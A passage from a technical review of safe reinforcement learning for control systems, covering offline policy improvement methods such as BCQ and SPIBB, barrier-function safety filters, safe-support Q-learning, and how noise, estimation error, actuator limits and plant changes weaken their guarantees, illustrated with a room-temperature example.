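where $\mathcal B$ is the log. On the three-setting plant, the maximum now covers only 18 and 20 degrees, so both estimates stay correct and the agent runs at 20. For a deterministic system with a separate value for each state and action, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as the old one from any state in the log. The log must contain what happened next after every recorded step, unless the episode ended there. On a random system there is no such guarantee, because a single lucky record can make a bad action look good.

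With continuous settings, an exact match almost never occurs. The practical algorithm, BCQ, trains a network to propose actions like those in the log, allows a small adjustment to each proposal, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. In every experiment, it matched or beat the policy that collected the data. In one, that policy acted at random 30 per cent of the time and added noise to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this policy because the log contained both good and bad choices to separate. When the data came from an expert, copying the expert worked best.

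This restriction also prevents the agent from finding a better action outside the log. If the plant had used only 30 units at 22 degrees, the restricted agent would still run at 20. And if the old controller always took the same action in a given state, the agent can choose only that action, so its policy is the same as the old controller's.

Pessimism is less strict because it allows rare actions but lowers their estimated value. *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) describes a version by Petrik and co-authors that subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ from the reward, where $N$ is the number of times the log contains that action in that state. Suppose the penalty is $10/\sqrt N$ and lower use is better. A familiar setting with 10,000 records and an average use of 40 units then counts as 40.1. A rarer one with four records and an average of 38 counts as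 43, so the agent stays with the familiar setting. It would switch if the rarer setting had 23 records at the same average, but it can't collect those records without choosing that setting.

A larger penalty protects against more errors but also rules out more real improvements. Robust methods are even more cautious. They choose the policy with the best worst-case result across all the plants that could plausibly have produced the log. Simão notes that these methods tend to be overly conservative.

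### Changing the old policy only where the data allow

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes a method, SPIBB, that uses the old policy, called the baseline, where the data contain few records. The method counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold, $N_\wedge$, the new policy must choose that action with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records.

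Suppose that on hot afternoons the old policy chose three settings with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the log contains them 42, 12 and 6 times. With a threshold of 10, SPIBB keeps the third setting at 0.1, whatever its estimated value. If the second setting looks better than the first, SPIBB gives the second the remaining 0.9. A relaxed variant may lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. If the third setting looks worst, this variant drops it and always uses the second. The guarantee does not cover the relaxed variant, although it was even safer than the strict one in Laroche and colleagues' experiments.

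The guarantee for the strict version is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's return is at most $\zeta$ below the old one's. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, write out the threshold that this requires:

$$N_\wedge=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return. One of Laroche and colleagues' test problems is a grid of 25 squares with four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. For a confidence of 95 per cent and a tolerated loss of a tenth of $V_{\max}$, the formula gives about 33 million records for every action that the new policy may change. At one record every five minutes, collecting the records for one action in one state would take about 310 years.

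Experimenters therefore tune the threshold. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses 10. At that threshold, the theorem for the grid allows a loss of about 180 times $V_{\max}$, minus the improvement that the model predicts. Two returns can never differ by more than twice $V_{\max}$, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. Wienhöft and colleagues prove a tighter bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of states rather than the number itself, which helps greatly on large problems. On the small grid, however, most of the requirement comes from $\zeta$ and $\gamma$. Even without the factor $2^{|S|}$, the requirement would still exceed 10 million records.

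The case for SPIBB at usable thresholds is therefore experimental. Laroche and colleagues generated a random log, trained a policy and measured it, and repeated this 100,000 times per environment. They report that SPIBB beat the existing methods both on average and in the worst runs. Simão's results on Taxi, a simulated problem with 500 states, show how much caution costs and what else can replace it. These are the scores after training on 50 logged episodes, where higher is better:

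| Policy | Average score | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | −25.91 | −27.09 |
| Greedy on the fitted model | −16.43 | −27.24 |
| SPIBB | −24.36 | −26.54 |
| Relaxed SPIBB | −16.60 | −19.70 |
| SPIBB, structure known | −5.94 | −9.72 |
| Relaxed SPIBB, structure known | −1.08 | −4.32 |
| Greedy, structure known | 5.56 | −4.71 |

Strict SPIBB avoided the bad runs of the greedy policy but gained little. "Structure known" means the designer told the algorithm which variables affect which others. Knowing the structure improved the results far more than caution did, and even the greedy policy's bad runs then beat the old policy. With only a few episodes, however, the greedy policies were worse than the old one, while every version of SPIBB was safe. Simão had set the thresholds by searching for the smallest values that kept the algorithms safe, which an operator can't do without trying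 unsafe ones.

SPIBB has the same difficulty with deterministic controllers as the methods that stay within the record. If the old policy never took an action in some situation, the action's count and probability there are both zero, and SPIBB keeps the probability at zero. Simão shows that knowing which variables affect each other can overcome this. In a row of three rooms, for example, the first room's next temperature doesn't depend on the third's, because the two share no wall. Records of a cooling action from days when the third room was warm therefore also show how the action affects the first room when the third is cool. The agent can use them to predict the action's effect in situations where the old controller never took it. In a simulated computer network with a deterministic old policy, only the algorithms with this kind of knowledge found an improvement. The knowledge wouldn't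 help with a setting that the old controller never changed.

### Testing a new policy on the log

Before deploying a new policy, an operator cannot tell how well it would perform just by checking its value estimates on held-out records, because those records contain only the old policy's actions. Ostrovski and colleagues trained a network purely to evaluate a fixed policy. The network estimated the values of that policy's usual actions well but misjudged the unusual ones, and a nearly greedy policy based on its estimates failed.

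If the old policy was random, importance weighting can estimate the new policy's performance without a model. It multiplies each logged episode's return by

$$\rho=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ the old one. Episodes that the new policy would produce more often count for more. One approach that Simão describes trains a policy on half of the log, tests it on the other half in this way, and keeps the old policy if the new one fails.

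The weights become unreliable over long episodes. Suppose the old policy chose between two settings with equal probability and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 at each step. Over a day of five-minute decisions, which is 288 steps, the average squared weight reaches about 80,000. The operator would need roughly 8 million days of records to reduce the standard error of the average weight to 0.1.

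The method fails completely when the old policy is deterministic. Suppose the log covers 70 cool days, each using 10,000 units of energy, and 30 hot days, each using 15,000. The new policy differs from the old one only on hot days. The old policy never took the new action on those days, so every recorded hot day gets a weight of zero. The estimate for the new policy is then 7,000 units per day, compared with 11,500 for the old one, an apparent saving of 39 per cent. Dividing by the sum of the weights, a common correction, gives 10,000 and an apparent saving of 13 per cent. Both apparent savings come entirely from leaving out the hot days. Simão shows that SPIBB can work with an estimate of the old policy when its probabilities are unknown, but estimating a deterministic policy doesn't add the missing actions to the log.

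Without randomness, the operator has to use a model or a value function to predict what the missing actions would have done. Simão cites work by Hallak and co-authors where known structure made model-based estimates accurate. Records from several old controllers can also help, if no unlogged condition affected both the choice of controller and the result. Otherwise, the operator can at least see how much of the forecast is a guess. If the log has no case similar to the new policy's action for 30 days out of 100, it provides evidence about the policy only for the other 70.

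### After the next deployment

A deployed agent can repeat the cautious update because each new policy adds its own data to the log. Whether it keeps improving depends on where those data vary.

If the old controller is deterministic and nothing is known about structure, strict SPIBB returns the same controller. The next log then contains the same actions, so further updates change nothing either. The method is safe, but the agent never moves beyond the actions already in its record.

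If the old controller was random, strict SPIBB can keep collecting records of rare actions. In the hot-afternoon example it still chooses the third setting on 10 per cent of visits, so the four missing records arrive after about 40 more visits, and the algorithm can then change how often it chooses that setting. The relaxed variant may have dropped the setting after six unlucky records, and the count then stays at six. Laroche and colleagues mention that the relaxed variant may lose its advantage when batches are repeated, because it may then be better to keep exploring the rare actions. The strict variant gets its new information from the old policy's randomness, which an operator who forbids exploratory actions may also want to remove.

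The guarantees also weaken with repetition. Twelve monthly updates, each with 95 per cent confidence, together guarantee only 40 per cent confidence if nothing is known about how their failures overlap, and the losses tolerated in each update can add up. Dividing $\delta$ by twelve restores the combined confidence to 95 per cent and raises the required threshold only slightly, since $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm, but it doesn't prevent the losses from accumulating.

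When settings are continuous, the agent can also learn by moving slightly beyond its record. Suppose the energy use of the three-setting plant follows a smooth curve through 42 units at 18 degrees, 40 at 20 and 60 at 22. An agent that extrapolates the straight line from its logged data, but may go only half a degree past the logged range, will choose 20.5 degrees. The plant then uses 42.9 units per step, which is 2.9 more than at 20 degrees, whereas 22 degrees would have used 20 more. With records at three temperatures, the agent can now fit a curve, which has its minimum near 19.2 degrees at about 38.2 units. It has improved on the old controller without an exploratory action, because it chose 20.5 degrees as the setting it rated best. If the plant had always run at 20 degrees, though, the agent would have had no line to follow and no reason to move in either direction.

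## What keeps the system within safe limits while it learns?

A ban on exploratory actions removes one source of danger, but a greedy action can do just as much harm if the agent's value estimates are wrong. The agent that wrongly chose 22 degrees only wasted energy, but it would have made the same choice if that setting had overheated the servers. The guarantees for cautious policy updates don't prevent this, because they limit how far the average return may fall, not which states the plant may enter. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic".

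An agent can explore safely if someone has already made sure that every action available to it is harmless. The system therefore needs a separate mechanism to keep it within safe limits, whether or not it explores.

### The barrier condition

A safe set contains the states the designer allows, usually defined as those where some function $h(x)$ is at least zero. The set is forward invariant under a controller if every path that starts inside it stays inside. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, define safety in these terms.

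Take a continuous-time version of the scalar plant, in which $x$ is the number of degrees by which a room is above its target and time is in minutes:

$$\dot x=0.2x+u$$

The room must not be more than 10 degrees too warm, so $h(x)=10-x$. An agent that has wrongly learned that the input has no effect will set $u$ to zero to reduce control effort. If the room starts 8 degrees too warm, it would then reach the limit in just over a minute.

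To prevent this, the designer can require that the remaining margin never shrinks faster than in proportion to itself:

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h$$

If this always holds, $h(t)$ is at least $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero. In the example, $\dot h=-0.2x-u$, so with $\alpha=1$ the condition becomes $u\le10-1.2x$. At 5 degrees the agent may heat by up to 4 degrees per minute. At 9 degrees it must cool by at least 0.8 degrees per minute, and at the limit by at least 2.

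A safety filter checks each proposed action against this bound and replaces any action that violates it with the nearest one that satisfies it. The mistaken agent could leave the cooling off until the room was 8.3 degrees too warm. The filter would then cool just enough for the excess to approach 10 degrees without reaching it.

### A safeguard that does not depend on learning

Several earlier learning controllers added a barrier term to the cost, so that the agent would learn to avoid the limit. Cohen and Belta (2023), in *Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions*, object that such a controller is safe only if learning converges, which depends on excitation conditions that nobody can verify in practice. They leave the limit out of the cost and add a fixed safeguard to the learned policy $\hat u$:

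$$u=\hat u(x)-c_b\,g(x)^{\top}\nabla B(x)^{\top},\qquad B(x)=\left(\frac1{h(x)}-\frac1{h(0)}\right)^2$$

Here $g$ is the known effect of the input and $c_b$ is a gain. $B$ is zero at the target and grows without bound towards the limit. In the example, with $c_b=1$, the safeguard's push is 0.008 at 5 degrees, 1.8 at 9 and 1,980 at 9.9. If the learned policy does nothing, the room settles at 9 degrees, where the push cancels the warming. If the policy mistakenly adds 5 degrees of heat per minute, the room settles at about 9.35. The designer can calculate the push without knowing the growth rate of 0.2. If the true rate were 0.4 and the policy did nothing, the room would settle at 9.2.

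Cohen and Belta prove that the state never reaches the limit if it starts inside the safe set and three further conditions hold:

- the plant's own drift stays finite near the limit;
- the input always has some effect, and near the limit it can change $h$;
- the learned part of the input stays bounded, which the learning rule ensures by capping its weights.

Close to the limit, the push outweighs everything else, so $B$ has to fall. $B$ therefore can't become infinite, and the state can't reach the limit. This holds even if the learned values are wrong or never converge.

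The agent learns the value function mainly by Bellman-error extrapolation at simulated states near the real one, so the plant doesn't have to enter risky states. This calculation uses the learned policy without the safeguard, because the safeguard's push would distort the policy's values. A second theorem shows that the state and the learning errors eventually stay within a bounded region, but Cohen and Belta acknowledge that a designer can't confirm the theorem's conditions beforehand, so the method's guarantee is stronger for safety than for learning.

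One test of the safeguard used a simulated plant with two state variables and a curved limit, while the drift was also being learned from stored data. With the safeguard, the plant reached its target without crossing the limit. The learned policy alone also reached the target but crossed the limit several times. A third controller, with the barrier in its cost function, crossed the limit at first because the plant got there before the agent had learned to avoid it. It only later learned a safe policy.

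This plant doesn't quite meet the conditions, because its input has no effect on the line where the second state variable is zero. Cohen and Belta allow for such points if the plant's own drift carries it inwards from the limit, as it does here where the limit meets that line.

In another simulation, a robot had to reach a target behind a round obstacle. The exact optimal policy for the problem without the obstacle heads straight for the target. When this policy was combined with the safeguard, the robot got stuck where the pull towards the target balanced the push from the obstacle. The robot also got stuck with the learned policy, but the policy's weights kept changing until the robot found a way round. The theorems don't guarantee such an escape, and the robot would have stayed stuck if the learner had settled on the exact optimal policy. Kushwaha and Biron list deadlock among the open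 problems of barrier methods.

Choosing $c_b$ also involves a compromise. With $c_b=0.001$, the safeguard hardly interferes until the room is very close to the limit, and the room settles at 9.9 degrees instead of 9. But from there, moving another 0.05 degrees toward the limit makes the safeguard's push eight times stronger. Cohen and Belta warn that a very small gain can require larger inputs than the actuators can deliver.

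### Putting the limit inside the value function

*Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States* criticizes this design on two grounds. The learning theorem needs a bound on the slope of $B$, which may be hard to obtain near the limit, and the combined controller isn't optimal because the learned policy takes no account of the obstacle. The paper instead adds the barrier to the plant's state as an extra variable:

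$$z=\beta(x)-\beta(0),\qquad \beta(x)=\frac{K}{h(x)}$$

where $K$ is a constant. The real state is inside the safe set exactly when $z$ is finite. The cost includes $z^2$, so the value function itself makes states near the limit expensive, and the agent can plan a route that takes the limit into account.

The two methods are similar. Apart from a constant factor, $z^2$ is Cohen and Belta's $B$. If $z^2$ is one of the value function's features, as in the paper's simulation, it adds the same kind of push to the policy as their safeguard. However, the designer fixes the safeguard's gain $c_b$, whereas the agent learns the weight on $z^2$. If the estimated weight falls to zero, the push from $z^2$ disappears, and if it becomes negative, the push points towards the limit.

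Safety therefore again depends on learning. The theorem applies only when the plant's initial state and the initial errors in the weights and the model are within a certain bound, and an operator doesn't know those errors. The proof also requires a history stack of full rank, sufficiently varied simulated states and large enough gains.

In the simulation, a plant with four unknown parameters starts at $(2.5,4)$, and an obstacle of radius 0.5 is centred at $(1,2)$. The barrier-state controller avoided the obstacle, and its parameter errors converged to zero. A barrier-function controller from Cohen and co-authors kept a larger distance from the obstacle. The paper treats the closer route as an advantage of barrier states, but it gives no cost figures to show that this route was better. For a plant that must never cross its limit, there is a stronger case for the fixed safeguard, because its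 guarantee holds while the agent's value estimates are still wrong.

### Q-learning from a policy that stays safe

Both designs need to know how the input affects the plant. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, instead rely on a behaviour policy that never leaves the safe set. It doesn't have to perform well, but it does have to be random enough to try different actions. The agent collects data only with this policy, $\pi_b$, and replaces the maximum in Q-learning with a softer target:

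$$y=r+\gamma\lambda\ln\sum_{a'}\tilde\pi_b(a'\mid s')\,e^{Q(s',a')/\lambda}$$

$\tilde\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy with a small probability added to every action, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the target favours that policy's usual actions. After this stage, the agent derives a final policy whose action probabilities are proportional to $\tilde\pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$.

This makes data collection safe if $\pi_b$ is safe, but it doesn't guarantee that the final policy will be. Suppose $\pi_b$ chooses equally often between two safe actions with values of 10 and 12, and never takes a dangerous third action. The network wrongly estimates the third action's value as 20, and $\tilde\pi_b$ gives it a probability of 1 per cent. With $\lambda=5$, the target uses a next-state value of 11.3 instead of 20, and the final policy takes the dangerous action about 6 per cent of the time. With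 $\lambda=1$, the value is 15.4 and the policy takes that action 98 per cent of the time. Neither setting rules out the dangerous action, so enforcing a hard limit also requires a filter.

Lim and colleagues tested the method on two standard simulated tasks. In FrozenLake, an agent must cross a 16-square grid without falling into a hole. A hand-written behaviour policy gave zero probability to moves that led into holes. Both the new method and ordinary Q-learning learned policies that beat the behaviour policy. The new method learned faster and its results varied less.

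In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Lim and colleagues counted any tilt beyond 9 degrees as unsafe, and trained a network to imitate a conventional controller with some randomness. With only two actions available, their method reached the best possible score, while most other methods failed or were unstable. In most groups of policies with similar scores, its policies also had the lowest share of episodes with an unsafe tilt, though that share wasn't always zero. The method did poorly with continuous actions when it had to estimate the behaviour policy from a stored dataset, which Lim and colleagues attribute to errors in that estimate.

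The online version explores within a region already believed to be safe, where its behaviour policy takes random actions so that the agent can compare them. The version that uses a stored dataset takes no new exploratory actions, but it needs a log that is both safe and varied, which a deterministic controller doesn't produce. Lim and colleagues call the assumption that the behaviour policy stays inside the safe set "primarily conceptual", and accept a small probability of unsafe states in practice.

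### Who supplies the safe set?

In all three methods, the designer has to supply the safe set or a policy known to stay inside it. The safe set can be smaller than the limit allows. Suppose the room's cooler can remove at most 1.5 degrees per minute. Above 7.5 degrees the room warms faster than that, so no controller can stop it from eventually passing 10. The usable safe set ends at 7.5, so a barrier built for 10 would act too late. Cohen and Belta's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the controller can push as hard as necessary.

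Finding that boundary takes one line of arithmetic for a room with one temperature, but it is a hard computation for a plant with many state variables. Kushwaha and Biron identify high-dimensional and partly observed systems as the main obstacle to wider use. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) makes the task somewhat easier by showing that constraints learned from data don't have to be accurate everywhere, as long as they exclude a "critical set" of state-action pairs that would lead to failure. In the room, a constraint that stops every action from taking the temperature past 7.5 can be wrong about what happens at 9, because the room never gets there. But a log of trouble-free operation contains no failures, so the agent can't find the critical set from it without a model or other outside knowledge.

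### When caution needs exploration

A filter that relies on a wrong model can fail. If the designer believes the room's growth rate is 0.1 when it is actually 0.2, the bound becomes $u\le10-1.1x$. An agent that cools only as much as this bound requires will let the room pass the limit and settle at 11.1 degrees.

If the designer knows only that the rate is between 0.1 and 0.3, the filter can assume 0.3. The room then stays safe, but an agent that cools as little as possible can't let it get warmer than about 9.1 degrees. If better estimates narrowed the range to 0.19–0.21, the agent could let the room reach 9.9 degrees. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) proves a similar result for linear plants. Under persistent excitation, the part of the safety margin that allows for model error shrinks to zero, while the part that allows for random disturbances remains.

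A system whose motion varies too little for its parameter estimates to converge can stay safe, but its safety margins may stay wide. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) presents a method that guarantees safety for bounded uncertainty even if the estimates never converge. In one of its simulations, the system moved at nearly constant speed and the estimates stayed wrong, but it stayed within its limits. In another, a curved path around an obstacle provided enough variation for the estimates to converge.

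A wider margin doesn't help if the designer isn't sure which direction the input moves the system. Suppose one unit of input might either warm or cool the room by one degree per minute. At 9 degrees, the barrier condition requires $u\le-0.8$ in the first case and $u\ge0.8$ in the second, so no input is safe in both. At 3 degrees, any input between −6.4 and 6.4 is safe in both, and a brief test would show which case is true. A greedy agent that believes the input has no effect wouldn't run the test, so it could reach 9 degrees without knowing how to cool the room.

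Some safe-control methods explore deliberately. The controller in *Safe Event-triggered Gaussian Process Learning for Barrier-Constrained Control* (2024) enlarges its input when the input's effect is too uncertain for the barrier condition. This generally worsens control, so the controller does it only while collecting data. *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (2023) chooses exploratory inputs that provide the information its safety condition needs. In simulations of a car's cruise control and a quadrotor, this took less data than random inputs. A strict ban on exploratory actions can therefore make a poorly understood plant less safe. A designer who already knows the sign and rough size of the input's effect doesn't face this problem.

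### Does a filter remove data that the learner needs?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not reduce an agent's final performance. Many researchers have assumed that filters hinder learning, because they prevent the agent from trying some actions and can leave it repeatedly proposing actions that the filter then overrides. The filter in the paper changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which a controller can keep it safe. The paper treats this filter as part of the environment. Every safe policy is still available to the agent, and any other policy becomes safe when it passes through the filter. The best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, therefore performs as well as the best safe policy in the original one.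 In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated safety tasks, the filtered agents had no safety violations during training, and their final scores matched or exceeded those of unfiltered agents.

The theorem requires a perfect filter, and adding a margin for model error makes the filter imperfect. For example, if the cheapest safe policy keeps the room at 9.8 degrees, the filter that assumes a growth rate of 0.3 rules it out. The theorem also doesn't remove the need for varied data. It shows that an algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in a filtered one, but a greedy agent that gets stuck without a filter can still get stuck when one is added.

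Because a filter can change an agent's actions, the log should contain both the proposed and the applied action. At 9 degrees, for example, the original filter turns proposed inputs of 0, 2 and 5 into the same applied input of −0.8, so a log of proposals would appear to show the effects of three inputs when it shows the effect of only one. An agent can still use that log to learn the value of its proposals under this filter, but learning a model of the plant requires the applied inputs. Records of proposals alone also become misleading once engineers change the filter's margin.

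## Which deployment conditions weaken the guarantees?

Most theorems about stored data assume exact measurements, a plant that never changes and actuators that deliver whatever the controller commands. Real plants violate all three assumptions. Some violations only make the agent's estimates less accurate, but others make the agent converge to a wrong answer even though the stored data still passes every check.

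### Noise in the next state

Random disturbances add scatter to every estimate. In value learning they can also cause a bias that a longer log doesn't remove. Suppose disturbances of variance $w$ push the scalar plant at every step, so that under $u=-0.7x$ the next gap is $0.5x$ plus a random amount. The total cost now grows for ever, so the agent instead estimates the average cost per step, $\lambda$, and the extra cost $px^2$ of starting from gap $x$ rather than zero. On average, its records satisfy

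$$p\,(x^2-x'^2)=1.49x^2-\lambda$$

The correct $p$ is still 1.987, but ordinary least squares on a long log gives 0.745, which is half of 1.49. Least squares would give the same half on any plant that has settled into a steady pattern, whatever its growth factor, so the estimate contains no information about the dynamics.

The $p$ with the smallest squared error is too small because the next state $x'$ is part of the regressor. The error on a record is $e=1.49x^2-\lambda-p(x^2-x'^2)$, so $p$ multiplies the random part of $x'^2$, and a smaller $p$ shrinks this noise.

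An instrumental variable corrects the bias. This is a quantity that varies with the regressor but is unrelated to the noise. The features of the current state qualify, because the disturbance comes after them. Instead of minimizing the squared errors, the agent chooses $p$ and $\lambda$ so that

$$\sum_j e_j=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_j x_j^2\,e_j=0$$

The disturbances average out in both sums, and $p$ converges to 1.987. With more features, each has its own such equation, and the method is called least-squares temporal-difference learning. If the disturbances are normally distributed, the standard error of $p$ after 10,000 records is about 2 per cent of its value. At one record every five minutes, collecting them takes five weeks.

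The correction changes how the agent should manage its stack. Noise makes $x^2-x'^2$ vary even when the current states hardly differ, so the smallest eigenvalue of $\Omega$ can be large even when the stack holds too little information. The operator should instead test the matrix that multiplies the weights in the new equations. Choosing records by the size of their regressors also favours those with large disturbances, which then no longer average out. Choosing by the current state and action avoids this. Sensor noise requires a further change, because the same noisy reading appears in both the instrument and the regressor. If sensor errors are independent from step to step, the agent can use the previous reading as the instrument.

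An agent that fits a model of the plant avoids the bias from disturbances because it regresses the next state on the recorded state and action, so the disturbances affect only the quantity it predicts. Sensor noise would still bias the fit.

### When noise decides where the controller settles

A similar bias appears in the model-reference controller of Wang and colleagues. It applies $u=\hat Kx+\hat Lr$, where $r$ is the command, to make the plant $\dot x=Ax+Bu$ match the matrices $A_m$ and $B_m$ of the reference model. When disturbances also act on the plant and the data satisfy the image condition, the remaining mismatch converges to

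$$\left[A_m-A-B\hat K\quad B_m-B\hat L\right]\;\to\;\bar W D^{\dagger}\begin{bmatrix}I&0\\A_m&B_m\end{bmatrix}$$

Here $D$ is the average of $zz^{\top}$ over the records, where $z$ stacks a recorded state and its rate of change, and $D^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $D$. The matrix $\bar W$ is the average product of the disturbance with $z^{\top}$. It doesn't shrink to zero as the number of records grows, because the recorded rate of change contains the disturbance.

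The room $\dot x=0.2x+u$ shows the size of the effect. Suppose the reference model has $A_m=-1$, and the recorded states, inputs and disturbances are uncorrelated. If the inputs have variance $U$ and the disturbances variance $W$, the controlled room ends up with the coefficient

$$0.2-1.2\,\frac{U}{U+W}$$

Without noise, the coefficient is −1, as intended. When the disturbances and inputs have equal variance, it is −0.4, so the room returns to its target more slowly. When the disturbances have five times the variance of the inputs, the coefficient reaches zero and the room no longer returns to its target. A log could have this ratio if the previous controller barely varied its inputs.

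Wang and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. Let $\kappa$ be the smallest number for which $\bar W^{\top}\bar W\preceq\kappa^2D^2$, so that a small $\kappa$ means a high signal-to-noise ratio. Apart from a technical condition on eigenvalues, the limit is certain to be stable if

$$\kappa^2\,(I+A_m^{\top}A_m)\prec A_m^{\top}A_m$$

In the room, this holds until the disturbances have about 2.3 times the variance of the inputs. The condition is necessary and sufficient for the whole set of closed-loop systems that $\kappa$ allows, but the real plant is only one member of that set. An operator also can't calculate $\kappa$ from the log, which doesn't contain the disturbances, so someone has to supply a bound on them.

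The simulations show how cautious the condition is. Wang and colleagues ran a model of an aircraft 500 times at each of seven noise levels. Each run began with three seconds of random inputs, and the controller then added 1,200 records over 12 seconds of operation. These are the percentages of runs that met the condition, and of runs in which the controller really was stable after 30 seconds:

| Noise level | Condition met, first three seconds only | Condition met, varying commands | Condition met, constant commands | Stable, varying commands |
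|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.06 | 88.2 | 100 | 91.4 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 17.2 | 87.6 | 30.2 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.2 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 79.2 |

At a noise level of 0.6, the controller was stable every time, but the condition almost never confirmed this. Varied ordinary commands helped much more than constant ones, which is encouraging for an agent that is not allowed to explore. However, the first three seconds were exploratory, and the theorem applies to a controller that imitates a model, not one that learns values.

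### Rates of change that no sensor measures

Continuous-time methods need rates of change, which an estimator can supply by running a copy of the model alongside the plant and correcting the copy whenever its state differs from the measured one. The copy is far off at first, so the estimated rates can be badly wrong, and a learner with a history stack reuses each bad rate at every update.

The singular-value rule can make this worse. The largest regressors often come from the plant's early movement, when the estimated rates have the most error, so the rule can keep the least accurate records indefinitely.

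In their 2017 paper on estimated rates, Kamalapurkar and colleagues solve this by purging. The learner keeps two stacks. It learns from the first while it fills the second with new records. The second replaces the first once three conditions hold:

- every slot contains a new record and the stack has full rank;
- its smallest singular value is at least a set fraction of the highest that the active stack has reached;
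- a minimum time has passed since the last replacement.

The learner then empties the second stack and starts filling it again. The minimum time lets the errors decay before the next replacement.

The first stack starts with arbitrary data, and the second receives the early, inaccurate rates. The learner therefore has to replace its stack at least twice before the data are clean, so the plant has to supply a full set of varied records twice. If it does, and the gains are large enough, the theorem shows that the designer can make the final parameter error arbitrarily small, but not zero.

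Kamalapurkar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm with four unknown friction coefficients between 1.1 and 8.45. At the lower of two noise levels, the steady error in the coefficients was 0.27, compared with 1.75 for a learner that calculated rates by numerical differentiation. At the higher level, the method's error rose to 0.46 and the other learner's to 17.55, which made the other learner's estimates useless. Both were tuned for the lowest error. However, the proof doesn't cover measurement noise, and the simulated controller received the true state, so sensor errors never affected the arm's motion.

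### Hidden states and limited actuators

If the sensors miss part of the state, the agent must estimate it, and the estimation error enters both the stored data and the safety check. Suppose the estimate of the room's temperature can be wrong by half a degree. The barrier condition $u\le10-1.2x$ must hold for every temperature the room might have, so it becomes $u\le9.4-1.2\hat x$, where $\hat x$ is the estimate. When the estimate is 9 degrees above target, the controller must cool by at least 1.4 degrees per minute instead of 0.8.

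*Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* (2025) takes this approach for a plant whose drift is unknown. A neural network learns the drift and helps estimate the state. Since the early estimates are poor, the method also keeps two stacks and purges the old one. Its theorem assumes that every new stack becomes rich within a fixed time, so the plant must keep producing varied data. The safety part also requires known bounds on the drift's effect near the limit, and knowledge of the direction in which each input moves the plant relative to that limit. The filter can then apply whatever input safety requires, however large.

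Ogri, Qureshi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Input-Constrained Control-Affine Nonlinear Systems*, respect actuator limits by capping every input, and use a safety margin that shrinks as the state estimate improves. Their simulations show that earlier barrier methods can break the safety limit if a designer simply replaces the true state with an estimate. But they assume that the designer knows the plant's dynamics, and their guarantee applies only if the plant starts close enough to its target. A designer with unknown dynamics, missing sensors and weak actuators can't combine the two guarantees just by combining the two controllers.

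In the room with the weak cooler, the usable safe set ended at 7.5 degrees above target. If the temperature estimate can be wrong by half a degree, the controller has to keep the estimate below 7 degrees above target. More data about the room could reduce this error, but it could not increase the cooler's power.

Actuator limits also affect value learning. Suppose the input of the scalar plant can't exceed 1.5 in either direction. At a gap of 4, the controller $-0.7x$ outputs −2.8, but the actuator applies only −1.5, so the next gap is 3.3. The total cost from the gap of 4 is about 44, while the quadratic value function that is correct near the target predicts 32. Replaying more records can't remove this error, because quadratic features can no longer represent the true values.

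For an agent that learns a model, though, an actuator limit can help the same way Schiffer and Janson's safety limit does. Here it changes the ratio of action to state from −0.7 to −0.375, provided the log contains the applied action of −1.5 and not the requested −2.8.

### When the plant changes

Old records can mislead even when they are accurate. Suppose the agent knows the effect of the input on the scalar plant and has to learn only the growth factor. Its stack holds 20 records with gaps of about 2.2, whose squares add up to 100, all from the time when the growth factor was 1.2. The factor then changes to $a$. If the agent learns from the stack and the current transition together, its estimate settles at

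$$\hat a=\frac{100\times1.2+x^2a}{100+x^2}$$

where $x$ is the current gap. If $a$ is now 1.4 and the gap is 0.1, the estimate is 1.20002. The stack still has full rank and a large eigenvalue, so the estimate converges quickly, but to the old value. The controller built on it costs 8 per cent more than the best one for the changed plant.

A larger change is more dangerous. If $a$ rises to 1.8, the old controller lets the gap grow by 0.6 per cent per step. The growing gap gradually moves the estimate and strengthens the controller, but only until the gap levels off at about 1.1. The singular-value rule doesn't help, because it rejects any new record with a smaller gap than those in the stack.

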